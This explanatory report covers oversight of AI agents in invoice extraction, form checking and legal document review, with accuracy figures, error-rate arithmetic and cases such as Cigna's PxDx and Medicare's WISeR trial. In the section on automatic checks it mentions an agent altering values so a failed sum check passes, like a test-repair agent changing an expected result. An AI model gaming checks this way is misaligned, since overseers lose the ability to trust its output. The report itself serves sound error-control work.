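Results for AI models depend heavily on the document and on whether the test scores individual fields or whole documents. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), Goh and Mueller report both measures. They work at Cleanlab, which sells software for finding errors in AI output. In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), Kumar, who works for another software vendor, tested an older model on real invoices.

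| Source | Material | Model | Fields right | Documents with every field right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and Mueller | Personal details in text | GPT-5 | 97.9% | 46% |
| Goh and Mueller | Financial news | GPT-5 | 94.9% | 70% |
| Goh and Mueller | Insurance claims | GPT-5 | 76.7% | 30% |
| Patel and colleagues | Synthetic bank cheques | GPT-5 | Different measure | 41.7% |
| Kumar | Real invoices | GPT-4o | About 74% | Not reported |

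A high score for individual fields can accompany a low score for whole documents, as with the partial and full scores for long computer tasks. The test in the first row asked for 56 kinds of personal detail and counted a document as wrong if it contained a single error.

Accuracy also varies between fields. The commercial systems that Patel and colleagues tested read amounts well but did much worse on dates. Training a small open model on about 3,000 sample cheques raised its share of fully correct cheques to 88.9%, well above that of any of the commercial systems, which had no such training.

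Models can fail completely on long forms. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a financial reporting form with 369 fields, and none returned a usable result for any of the seven documents. On loan agreements with 13 fields, the models that could open the files got 81% to 87% of the fields right. An office with a long form should therefore have the agent extract a few fields at a time.

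Newer models have replaced most of these, and many of the test documents are harder than a one-page invoice. Even so, the earlier cost example may be optimistic in assuming that the agent makes errors on 4% of invoices. With five fields per invoice, the agent would have to get about 99.2% of the fields right, and none of the models in the table did.

### Why running the agent twice is weaker than double entry

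Double entry works because two people seldom make the same mistake in the same field. If each independently gets 1% of fields wrong, both are wrong in 0.01% of fields. They agree on a wrong value even less often, since they may make different mistakes.

An office could imitate double entry at low cost by running the same agent twice and comparing the results, but the two runs are not independent. *How input data is checked for errors*, a teaching sheet from the exam board WJEC, gives the example of a website that asks for a new password twice, which catches a slip of the finger but not a Caps Lock key that was on both times. Similarly, a faint digit or an unfamiliar date format can mislead both runs in the same way.

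Let p be the error rate of each run and s the share of errors with a cause that affects both runs identically. The share of fields in which both runs agree on a wrong value is then at most about

s·p + ((1 − s)p)²

With illustrative figures of 1% for p and 30% for s, about 0.3% of fields would contain an undetected error, 30 times the figure for independent entries. In 2,000 fields a month, about six wrong values would go undetected. Halving p with a better agent would cut undetected errors to a quarter if the runs are independent, but only to about half if shared causes dominate.

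A single cause can produce errors across a whole batch. Patel and colleagues trained one of their models only on cheques dated 2024. When they tested it on 400 cheques in an unfamiliar style, it gave the date 06/05/2024 for every one. A second run would almost certainly have repeated the errors, so comparing the two runs would not have revealed them.

Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC ran each of two models five times on invoices and advertising orders (*Perception, Layout, and Validation*, 2026). Agreement between runs was a poor sign that a value was correct. They concluded that many errors are systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value each time.

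An office can estimate s from its audit sample by running the agent again on the audited invoices. If the second run repeats 12 of the first run's 40 errors, s is about 30%.

A second model from another company should share fewer errors with the first, though both may misread the same faint print. Kumar found a cheaper alternative, which is to send the same model two different requests. One names each field to extract, and the other has the model list whatever values it finds in the document. With the first, the model tends to invent values for missing fields, and with the second, it tends to overlook inconspicuous ones, so differences between the two results can reveal these errors. For the few most important fields, a person can provide the second entry.

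Somebody then has to resolve the mismatches. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), 412 students checked data with planted errors, and double entry was again the most accurate method. Where errors remained, the students had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper original, sometimes by adding a new error. The researchers suggest having a new person correct the mismatches. That person should look at the invoice before seeing either entry.

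### Checks that need no person

Ordinary software can catch many errors before a clerk sees the entry. Such checks are cheap and don't get tired, but each has gaps.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears on the page | An invented invoice number | A real number from the wrong row |
| The check digits are right | A misread digit in an account number | A fraudster's valid account number |
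| Net amount + tax = total | €1,480 instead of €1,840 | The wrong currency |
| The value is in the normal range | €1.84, or 31 February | 5 April instead of 4 May |
| The invoice matches the purchase order | The wrong supplier or amount | A second copy of the invoice |
| The invoice number is new for this supplier | A second copy of the invoice | A copy with an invented number |

Check digits are extra digits calculated from the rest of a number. In international bank account numbers (IBANs), they are chosen so that the full number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. In a shortened example, the account number 4471 gets the check digits 71, because 447171 leaves a remainder of 1. If an agent swaps two digits and reads 4741, the software rejects the number because 474171 leaves a remainder of 35. The method catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits.

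For the total, suppose the invoice lists €1,546.22 before tax and €293.78 in tax. These add up to €1,840, so an entry of €1,480 is off by €360. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by 9, as 360 is, so the software can suggest to the clerk that two digits were swapped.

The sum check works only if the agent read all three numbers from the page. If the agent calculated a missing total itself, the check will pass anyway. The software should therefore read the text of the scan separately and look for each value there. Jin and colleagues treat a value that isn't on the page as a strong sign of error, and one that appears in several places as ambiguous.

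A purchase order is stronger evidence than the invoice because it comes from the company's own records. If the company ordered four desks at €460 each including tax, the software can check the supplier, quantity and price on the invoice against the order. It should also compare the order with the delivery record, since the supplier may have billed for desks that never arrived.

When a check fails, the agent shouldn't keep changing values until the check passes. It might alter the tax to make the amounts add up, much as a test-repair agent might change an expected result. The software can let the agent reread the document once, but should keep the original values and show them to the clerk if the two readings differ.

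### Which fields to send to a person

After these checks, an office can send the doubtful fields to a person and accept the rest. To do this, it needs a score for each field that separates right values from wrong ones. The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is.

Researchers evaluate a confidence score by the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen right value than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would get 0.5 and perfect ones 1. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the models' stated confidence scored only 0.55 to 0.74. Kumar measured 0.69 for stated confidence on invoices, 0.71 for the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and 0.74 for agreement between five runs. A model can give high confidence to a number it has misread from a blurred scan, because its confidence doesn't take the blur into account.

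Scores that use evidence from the document do much better than the models' own confidence signals. Jin and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: whether the print is legible, whether the value is where similar documents usually have it, and whether it passes checks like those in the table. Adding a second model's answer helped a little more. The combined score achieved 0.91 to 0.99. When up to 10% of the fields that passed without review could be wrong, the combined score let through 49% to 72% of all fields, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% for the models' own signals.

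For an accounts office, a 10% error limit is far too loose. If 60% of 2,000 fields passed, up to 120 of them could be wrong. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy for the fields with the highest scores, which is closer to what an office needs. But the whole test had only 267 fields, so this figure reflects two errors at most.

Reviewing only a small share of documents can also miss most errors. Goh and Mueller describe companies that handle the 1–5% of cases with the lowest trust scores by hand and automate the rest. In their tests, however, even the best model got at least 23% of the documents wrong on every task. Reviewing 5% of the documents would have caught fewer than a quarter of the faulty ones, even if the scores had ranked the documents perfectly. The companies' documents may be easier to process.

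To set a cut-off, the office can sort fields from its audit by score and find the score above which errors are rare enough. It should then test that cut-off on new invoices, because trying many cut-offs on the same data and keeping the best one makes the result look too good. The rule of three again gives the number of fields to check. Dates may need a different cut-off from amounts.

### Fields that a person always enters

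Some fields should go to a person whatever their score, because an error in them would be serious and automatic checks can't rule it out. The person should type the value from the source without seeing the agent's value, as with the total on the review screen.

When an agent enters a supplier's new bank account number from an invoice, an accounts clerk can retype the number to check that the agent read it correctly. This doesn't show whether the invoice came from the supplier, so the clerk should also call the supplier on a number already on file, since the phone number on a forged invoice may also be forged.

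In a hospital, an agent that misses a decimal point can turn a dose of 2.5 mg into 25 mg, and a range check won't catch the error if some patients do receive 25 mg. Legal names are risky because two companies in the same group may have names that differ by only one word, and an error can bind the wrong company to a contract or send it a payment. The clerk can instead type the company's registration number and have the software fetch the name from the official register.

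Even double entry leaves some errors. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports six errors among 1,100 values that people had entered twice from medical test results. Two were in patients' record numbers, two in dates, one in a height and one in a gender code. An ordinary program that took the numbers from structured text gave fully consistent results in 100 cases. If a supplier can send its invoices as structured data, the company should import them and skip the reading step.

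### Keeping entries reversible

A staging table holds the agent's values outside the accounts until they have passed the checks. The agent can write to this table but not to the accounts. Microsoft's product supports this setup because its agent can return extracted values as structured data instead of typing them into another program.

Each row should keep the text exactly as printed ("1.840,00 €") beside the converted value (1840.00 euros), along with the source scan, the check results and the name of anyone who changed it. If a field is empty, the row should show whether the document had no value or the agent failed to find one. Ferguson and colleagues make a similar distinction when scoring models, because a missing value and an invented one do different kinds of harm.

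A program then loads the approved rows into the accounts and gives each batch a number. It rejects any row whose supplier and invoice number are already in the accounts, so an agent that saves a row twice doesn't create a duplicate. If an old accounts system can't import data, the agent may have to type in the approved rows, and the program should then compare each saved record with the approved row.

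Correcting or deleting a row in the staging table has no effect on the accounts. If the office discovers that the agent has been reading a British supplier's 04/05 as 5 April, it can reconvert all that supplier's dates in the staging table from the stored text, without returning to the scans. It can use the batch number to find the entries already in the accounts and reverse them before Friday's payments.

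## Form checking

People usually submit forms to get something, such as a grant, a permit or a refund of travel costs. If an agent wrongly objects to a form, the person who submitted it may have to start again or go without, and the office may never learn of the mistake. The office therefore has to measure wrong objections separately from missed defects.

### Complete, consistent, eligible

Suppose a city pays a childcare grant to families who earn less than €2,500 a month before tax. (All figures about this city are illustrative.) A mother fills in the form and attaches a payslip. The city must check whether her form is complete, whether its entries agree with each other and with the payslip, and whether her family qualifies.

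Fixed rules are the best way to check that a form is complete. An ordinary program can check that the income field contains a number and that a file is attached, and it can ask self-employed applicants for a tax return instead of a payslip. It gives the same answer every time and can show which field is empty. An AI model would add cost and a new source of error. The check is worth having, since Cigna, a US health insurer, says incomplete information is one of the most common reasons for delays when doctors ask it to approve a treatment in advance.

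A fixed rule can't easily tell whether the attached file is a payslip or a holiday photo, or find the right figure on payslips from hundreds of employers. A model can help with both. The mother entered €2,100, but her payslip shows €2,700 before tax and €2,100 after. The model can report that she seems to have entered her pay after tax instead of before tax.

The applicant's pay of €2,700 that month appears to be over the €2,500 limit for the grant, but it included a €300 bonus, and the city's rules allow an official to leave out exceptional income. Whether the bonus was exceptional may depend on whether she gets one every year and what her employer has promised. A program can compare her pay with the limit, but refusing the grant is a decision about a person, so she should be able to explain the bonus to someone with the authority to accept her explanation.

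### How many flags are wrong

Suppose the city receives 10,000 forms, of which 8% are defective. The agent flags 95% of the defective forms and 3% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Sound | 276 | 8,924 | 9,200 |
| Total | 1,036 | 8,964 | 10,000 |

The agent flags only 3% of sound forms, but sound forms so outnumber defective ones that about 27% of its flags are wrong (276 of 1,036). When it passes a form, it is wrong only about 0.4% of the time (40 of 8,964). The city can therefore rely on the agent much more when it passes a form than when it flags one.

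The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many applicants make mistakes. If the city redesigns the form and only 2% of applicants make a mistake, the same agent will produce 190 correct flags and 294 wrong ones, so 61% of its flags will be wrong. An office that improves its forms should expect this share to rise and not blame a model update.

The city could return every flagged form automatically or have an official check the flags first. Suppose the official takes five minutes per flag and recognises 90% of the wrong flags, and one in five applicants who get a form back gives up.

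| What happens to a flagged form | Staff time | Sound forms returned | Applicants with sound forms who give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software returns it | None at first | 276 | 55 |
| An official checks the flag | 86 hours | 28 | 6 |

The official's work keeps about 50 families in the process and takes about 104 minutes for each family kept. That seems a small amount of time for a childcare grant, especially as some of the 276 people would otherwise phone the city to complain. Checking all 10,000 forms by hand would take 833 hours.

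These numbers assume that she recognises wrong flags. Nearly three-quarters of the flags are right, so she could easily get used to agreeing with them. If she confirms every flag, the city will spend up to 86 hours and still return all 276 sound forms. The city can measure how well she recognises wrong flags by adding both falsely flagged sound forms and defective forms to her queue.

The one advantage of automatic returns is speed. For missing fields, the city can have both speed and safety by showing the message while the applicant is still filling in the form online. She can then add the missing value at once or submit the form with a note explaining why the field doesn't apply.

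### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

If the agent misses a defect, an auditor may later find it in the city's records, but the city usually learns that it wrongly refused a grant only if the applicant objects, and most people don't. US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour.

Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals.

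On those figures, insurers reversed at least 300,000 refusals, or roughly 10% of the total. Nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million unappealed refusals were wrong. The overall error rate was about 10% if all of them were right, and about 80% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true rate is probably in between, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Even a successful appeal doesn't always mean the checker made a mistake, because the patient may have sent a document that was missing the first time.

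The newsletter also describes a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth that has made a "90% error rate" famous. The figure is the share of challenged denials that the company reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure is very weak evidence about the denials that weren't challenged. A low appeal rate also doesn't prove that an office's refusals were right.

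Some people drop out before anyone refuses them. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who needed advance approval for a spinal injection under a new Medicare trial. He spent 10 hours on the road for two trips to his clinic, which then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form. He hasn't gone. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that patients in the same trial can appeal only after the doctor has provided the service and submitted a claim. A patient who gives up before treatment therefore can't appear in the appeal figures.

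The city can itself look for applicants who gave up after it returned a sound form. If it returned all 1,036 flagged forms automatically, about 207 applicants would give up, and about 55 of them would have sent a sound form. If an official checked a random 50 of these 207 forms without seeing the flags, she would expect to find about 13 sound ones. She could then phone those applicants and reopen their cases.

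### Notices that people can act on

About 152 of those who gave up would have sent a form with a real defect. Many of them may still have qualified, so the city should also make defects easy to correct.

The mother can't tell from a message such as "Your application does not meet the requirements" what she needs to correct. A better message would be: "In field 14 you gave your monthly income as €2,100. Your March payslip shows €2,700 before tax. Under rule 3 we count income before tax, but we can leave out exceptional payments. Please correct field 14, or tell us about any such payments, by 30 June." She can then correct that field without filling in the whole form again, mention the bonus, or point out that the agent misread the payslip.

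Naming the field and the rule also helps the official who checks the flag know where to look. The software should insert the rule's text from a fixed list, since a model might cite a rule that doesn't exist. If no rule on the list fits, the flag should go to the official, not the applicant. A corrected form should keep its original submission date, or a wrong flag could still cost a family a month's grant.

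### Cigna's sign-off in bulk

Cigna's claims process, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), shows how little a required human sign-off may involve. Software compares the treatment code with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair isn't on the company's list, the claim goes to a medical director (a doctor employed by Cigna), who can approve the denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an investigation of PxDx with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. It reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off a batch of 50 claims took only ten seconds.

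According to the investigation, Cigna wanted such a process because an ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had often been cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. PxDx let Cigna refuse them cheaply without checking instead, which meant the patient, rather than Cigna, might bear the cost of a mistake. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

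One patient, a physician, received a letter saying that a $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary". The test had shown a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records contained no earlier deficiency. He got the decision reversed only after an outside reviewer examined his file, seven months after the test.

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". In its public reply, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching without algorithms or AI, used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after the patient has received them. It says 94% of the claims are paid automatically, doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients for the rest, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna also disputes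 the 1.2-second figure. It says directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and that its letters give specific reasons and explain how to appeal.

Even by Cigna's account, the software finds only that two codes don't match. The doctor may have typed the wrong code, or the patient may have an unusual case. A letter stating that the test wasn't medically necessary draws a conclusion about the patient from this mismatch. Someone would have to look beyond the codes to support that conclusion, but Cigna's list of what directors review doesn't mention the patient's medical records.

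Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their direct claim for unpaid benefits. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, because Cigna had no PxDx denial letters for them and they offered no evidence that Cigna had used the process in their cases. The other three could continue to claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them. According to Courthouse News, the judge rejected the argument that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicted with the plan's wording. He was ruling on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, so he didn't decide how carefully the directors had worked.

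According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the parties were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the schedule the parties proposed in August, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request.

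### Medicare's trial of AI checking

In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, started a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. For certain treatments it considers prone to waste or fraud, doctors can request approval in advance or have their claim reviewed before payment. Six private companies use AI to compare the requests with Medicare's existing rules. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, any recommendation not to pay must come from a licensed clinician.

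The most useful early figures come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites The Washington Post. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed at first (22 of every 38). If the company had treated its first results as final, most of the refusals would have gone to patients whose treatment a physician was willing to approve. However, the figures cover one state and a short period, and some doctors may have sent more information between the two stages.

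HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, the company working in Texas, as saying its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". This division of work is right if the agent's approvals are more reliable than its flags, but it protects patients only if clinicians judge the remaining requests independently. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that clinicians with heavy workloads will do so.

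The companies must answer requests sent through their own portals within 72 hours or face corrective action, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. An executive at an Ohio urology group said the actual wait there was two weeks. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that in the first three months CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems.

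Patients have also received fewer of the treatments. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study by Neprash and Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, visits for spinal steroid injections fell 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other treatments fell 19.5%. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Refusals, delays and patients who never applied could all have contributed to the drop. Billing records alone don't show which treatments patients needed.

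CMS scores the companies on the accuracy and speed of their decisions and can cut their pay for poor results. Any office that hires a vendor should set payment terms carefully, because when Medicare once paid auditors a share of what they recovered, denials rose and appeals piled up, according to DLA Piper. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), lawmakers asked for figures on how long decisions take, how many requests the companies approve, refuse or dismiss, the main reasons for dismissal, and the appeal rate. An office running its own trial could record the same figures, plus the number of applicants who never came back.

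### What can pass without a person

For the childcare grant, the city could divide the work like this:

| Result of the check | Who acts on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A required field is empty | Software, before the applicant submits | She can fill it in at once or explain |
| The form is complete and its entries agree | Agent sends it on for a decision | Few such forms are defective, and an audit sample can measure how many |
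| An entry disagrees with an attachment | Official, before any notice goes out | About a quarter of these flags may be wrong |
| The applicant hasn't replied by the deadline | Official, after a reminder | Closing the case has the same effect as a refusal |
| The family appears to qualify | Official, and perhaps later software for small fixed amounts | The family may have to repay a grant paid by mistake |
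| The family appears not to qualify, or to qualify for less | Official | The rules may allow an exception |
| The form looks fraudulent | Official | An honest mistake can look the same |

The official should decide refusals one at a time, with the field, the matching line of the payslip and the rule on her screen. The city also has to give her enough time, and it can calculate the time per flag before any forms arrive. If it expects 1,036 flags and sets aside ten hours, she will have about 35 seconds for each.

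## Document review

When an agent sets a document aside as irrelevant, usually nobody opens it again. A lawyer who reads only the documents the agent selected will notice an irrelevant email among them but won't notice that an important one is missing.

Suppose a customer sues the furniture supplier because its desks collapsed. The supplier has to disclose the documents that bear on the dispute, and its lawyers have to find them among 100,000 emails, reports and spreadsheets. In a second case, a company wants to know which of its 200 supplier contracts renew automatically, so someone has to look for a renewal clause in each. (The figures for both cases are illustrative.)

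### Recall and precision

In document review, recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. If 1,000 documents are relevant and the agent selects 800 documents, of which 600 are relevant, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

Precision or recall alone can be misleading. An agent that selects every document has a recall of 100%, but if one document in ten is relevant, its precision is only 10%. When precision is low, the lawyers spend time reading irrelevant documents. Low recall may mean that nobody finds the email in which an engineer warned about the desk legs.

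### Technology-assisted review, step by step

In technology-assisted review, people judge some of the documents and software extends their judgement to the rest. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe the process in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells document review software.

The lawyers start by writing down what counts as relevant. For the collapsed desks, they might include any complaint about the legs but exclude complaints about late delivery.

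An experienced lawyer labels a random sample of documents, called the control set, to test the software. If the software is a language model, the person who writes its instructions shouldn't have seen the control set. Otherwise she may write instructions that suit those documents better than the rest.

Next, the software ranks or classifies the whole collection. Older systems learn from documents people have labelled, while a language model can work from the written criteria. The lawyers compare the software's results with the control set and revise the instructions or add examples.

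The team also needs to decide when to stop. With a ranked list, reviewers can read from the top until relevant documents become rare. A language model may instead sort documents into a few classes, such as relevant, borderline and not relevant, and the lawyers decide whether to include the borderline ones. Many lawyers treat a recall of 75% or 80% as enough, but Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the target should depend on what is at stake.

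Finally, people read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the review missed.

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) gave early evidence that technology-assisted review can work better than reading every document. They analysed a 2009 research exercise in which two teams using such methods got better results than the official assessors could have achieved by reading the whole collection. A federal court in New York approved the approach in 2012.

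*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) refines a method that keeps learning from each reviewer's decisions. The method can start from a short query or a single relevant document, and it continues until people have reviewed nearly all the relevant documents.

### How often reviewers disagree

Recall and precision depend on who decides what is relevant. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. If two lawyers each select 100 documents and agree on 50, their overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33.

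*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) lists earlier results in which the overlap between professional reviewers' judgments ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When one expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 0.602 to 0.806. An agent with 90% recall against one lawyer's labels could score much lower against a colleague's, even if neither lawyer was careless.

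### Checking the discarded documents

Suppose the agent selects 12,000 of the supplier's 100,000 documents, and 80% of them are relevant. It has found 9,600 relevant documents. A lawyer then reads a random 1,500 of the 88,000 discarded documents and finds 15 relevant ones, or 1%. This share is called the elusion rate. It suggests that the agent missed about 880 relevant documents, so

recall = 9,600 / (9,600 + 880) ≈ 92%

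The sample contains only 15 relevant documents, so the confidence interval for recall runs from about 87% to 95%, even if precision is exactly 80%.

Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of all relevant documents that the agent selected. Reading an elusion rate of 1% as a recall of 99% is a common mistake. If the agent had selected only 1,000 documents at the same precision, it would have found 800 relevant ones. With an elusion rate of 1% among the other 99,000, it would have missed 990 relevant documents, and its recall would have been only 45%.

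A company can't count on its opponent to demand this check. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case against LinkedIn in which an AI tool made the final relevance decisions, while people checked samples of each type of decision. In June 2026 the court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs hadn't pointed to a specific deficiency. Two days later, another court in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. The companies had different agreements and disputes with their opponents, so the rulings don't settle when a court will order disclosure.

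### When people filter the selection

If people read all the documents the agent selected but none it discarded, they can remove irrelevant documents, which raises precision, but they can't restore relevant ones the agent missed. They may also remove relevant documents, so recall can only stay the same or fall.

A recent comparison shows how large this loss can be. In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes a test that his law firm, Redgrave, ran on about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it showed someone complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding US federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

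Relativity's language-model tool, aiR for Review, had a recall of 87.7% (95% confidence interval 77.9% to 94.2%) and a precision of 28.6%. A 24-person team using Relativity's older ranking software had a recall of 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) and a precision of 39.2%. The AI review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team.

The team's own check had suggested a recall of 100%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the check sampled discarded documents in the standard way, so it couldn't detect relevant documents that reviewers had opened and wrongly rejected. Those rejections also went back to the ranking software as examples of irrelevant documents.

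The reanalysis by Cormack and Grossman supports this explanation. The ranking software had given the reviewers 97.2% of the relevant documents, so most of the loss occurred during their review. However, the software had given them about three-quarters of the whole collection, so it wasn't very selective.

If the same reviewers had also filtered the AI tool's selection, its recall would have fallen from 88% to 59.5%. Cormack and Grossman therefore consider the two methods comparable when people make the final decisions in both. They have a stake in this comparison, since they also report that their own continuous-learning method did as well or better.

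If reviewers in the desk case rejected a third of the 9,600 relevant documents found, 6,400 would remain and recall would fall from 92% to 61%. The final sample should therefore come from everything the company doesn't plan to disclose, including documents that reviewers rejected. The lawyer who reads the sample shouldn't see the earlier decisions.

The reviewer also should not see the agent's reasons at first. In the Redgrave test, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had called irrelevant and the AI tool had called relevant, this time with the tool's explanations. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, another six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, his first reading had found only 73 of the 83 relevant documents in the sample. But no second expert checked whether his changes were right, and nobody tested whether the explanations could also persuade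 him to change a correct decision.

### Other tests, and who ran them

Vendors, or law firms that work with their tools, ran most of the published comparisons between AI and human reviewers. *Beyond the Bar* (Reff, Traylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a language model in a live legal matter. In *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data*, Everlaw reports a test of its own product. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compares models with lawyers and billing staff at checking law firms' invoices. Keeling and three colleagues report an earlier Redgrave test in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy.

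| Test | Who ran it | Material | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reff and colleagues | Staff of Relativity and Redgrave Data | A live legal matter | 96% recall, 60% precision | About 55% recall |
| Earlier Redgrave test | Law firm, with a client and a vendor | 1,600 documents from a closed regulatory matter | 83.9% recall, 84.7% precision | Reviewers' labels served as the standard |
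| Opioid archive | The same law firm | 45,004 documents | 87.7% recall, 28.6% precision | 64.4% recall, 39.2% precision |
| Everlaw | The vendor | Four sets of litigation documents | Recall 36% better in the one direct comparison | First-level reviewers |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Staff of Onit, a legal software company | Lines on legal invoices | F-score up to 81% | 43% for the best group |

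(The F-score combines recall and precision as 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).)

Keeling published his summary of the opioid test on Relativity's website. Its title calls the study independent, but the summary doesn't identify the study's funder. The human reviewers came from Cimplifi, which also sells AI review and published its own account, *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review*. The reviewers didn't know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual.

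The two Redgrave tests used the same product, but precision was 84.7% in the earlier test and 28.6% in the opioid test. One reason is that 35% of the documents were relevant in the earlier test, compared with 7.3% in the opioid sample. At 7.3%, the earlier test's error rates would have given a precision of only about 45%. Precision also depends on the cut-off for relevance. Counting borderline documents as relevant in the earlier test would have raised recall to 96.2% but lowered precision to 58.4%.

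In that test, the tool couldn't use the documents' dates. For a question limited to 2023, it marked 93 documents as relevant, but only 17 were. It also had trouble with spreadsheets, and it couldn't tell whether a box was ticked, because the extracted text didn't include the tick. In one case, the software reported that the model had cited text that wasn't in the document.

The tool used a model from May 2024 that read only extracted text. A newer agent that reads the page as an image may recognise a ticked box, but a company should test this on its own forms.

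### Contracts with no such clause

When a model misses a clause during contract review, it answers "none". *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 categories of contract risk and measured how often they wrongly reported that a contract had no related clause. Buyers should ask vendors for this figure, since a model with a good average score can still make this error often.

Suppose 120 of the company's 200 contracts renew automatically. The agent reports a renewal clause in 110 contracts and is right about 108 of them. It reports none in the other 90, but 12 of those do renew. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 98%.

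Each of the 110 reported clauses takes a minute to check, so a reviewer can find the two false reports in under two hours. Reading the other 90 contracts in full, at half an hour each, would take 45 hours. If she reads a random 30 of them instead, she should find about four missed clauses in 15 hours, which would be enough to show that she can't rely on the agent when it reports no clause.

Ordinary software can first search the 90 contracts for words such as "renew" and "extend". The agent can also show the passage it found that is closest to a renewal clause, such as the section on the contract's duration. A reviewer may then notice the words "continues for successive one-year terms", which describe a renewal without using the word "renew".

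To measure accuracy, the company needs a set of contracts with agreed answers. For *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a comparison of a specialised model with general ones, at least two lawyers reviewed each of 24 contracts and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. A company can do the same, but 24 contracts is a small sample. An agent that got a given field right in all of them could still get it wrong in about 12% of contracts.

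### Linking each statement to a passage

A summary can also leave out something important. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 models on summaries of legal cases and found that precision was generally higher than recall, which suggests that the models omitted facts more often than they invented them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall fell from 63.6% for the shortest cases to 47.9% for the longest, while precision rose slightly.

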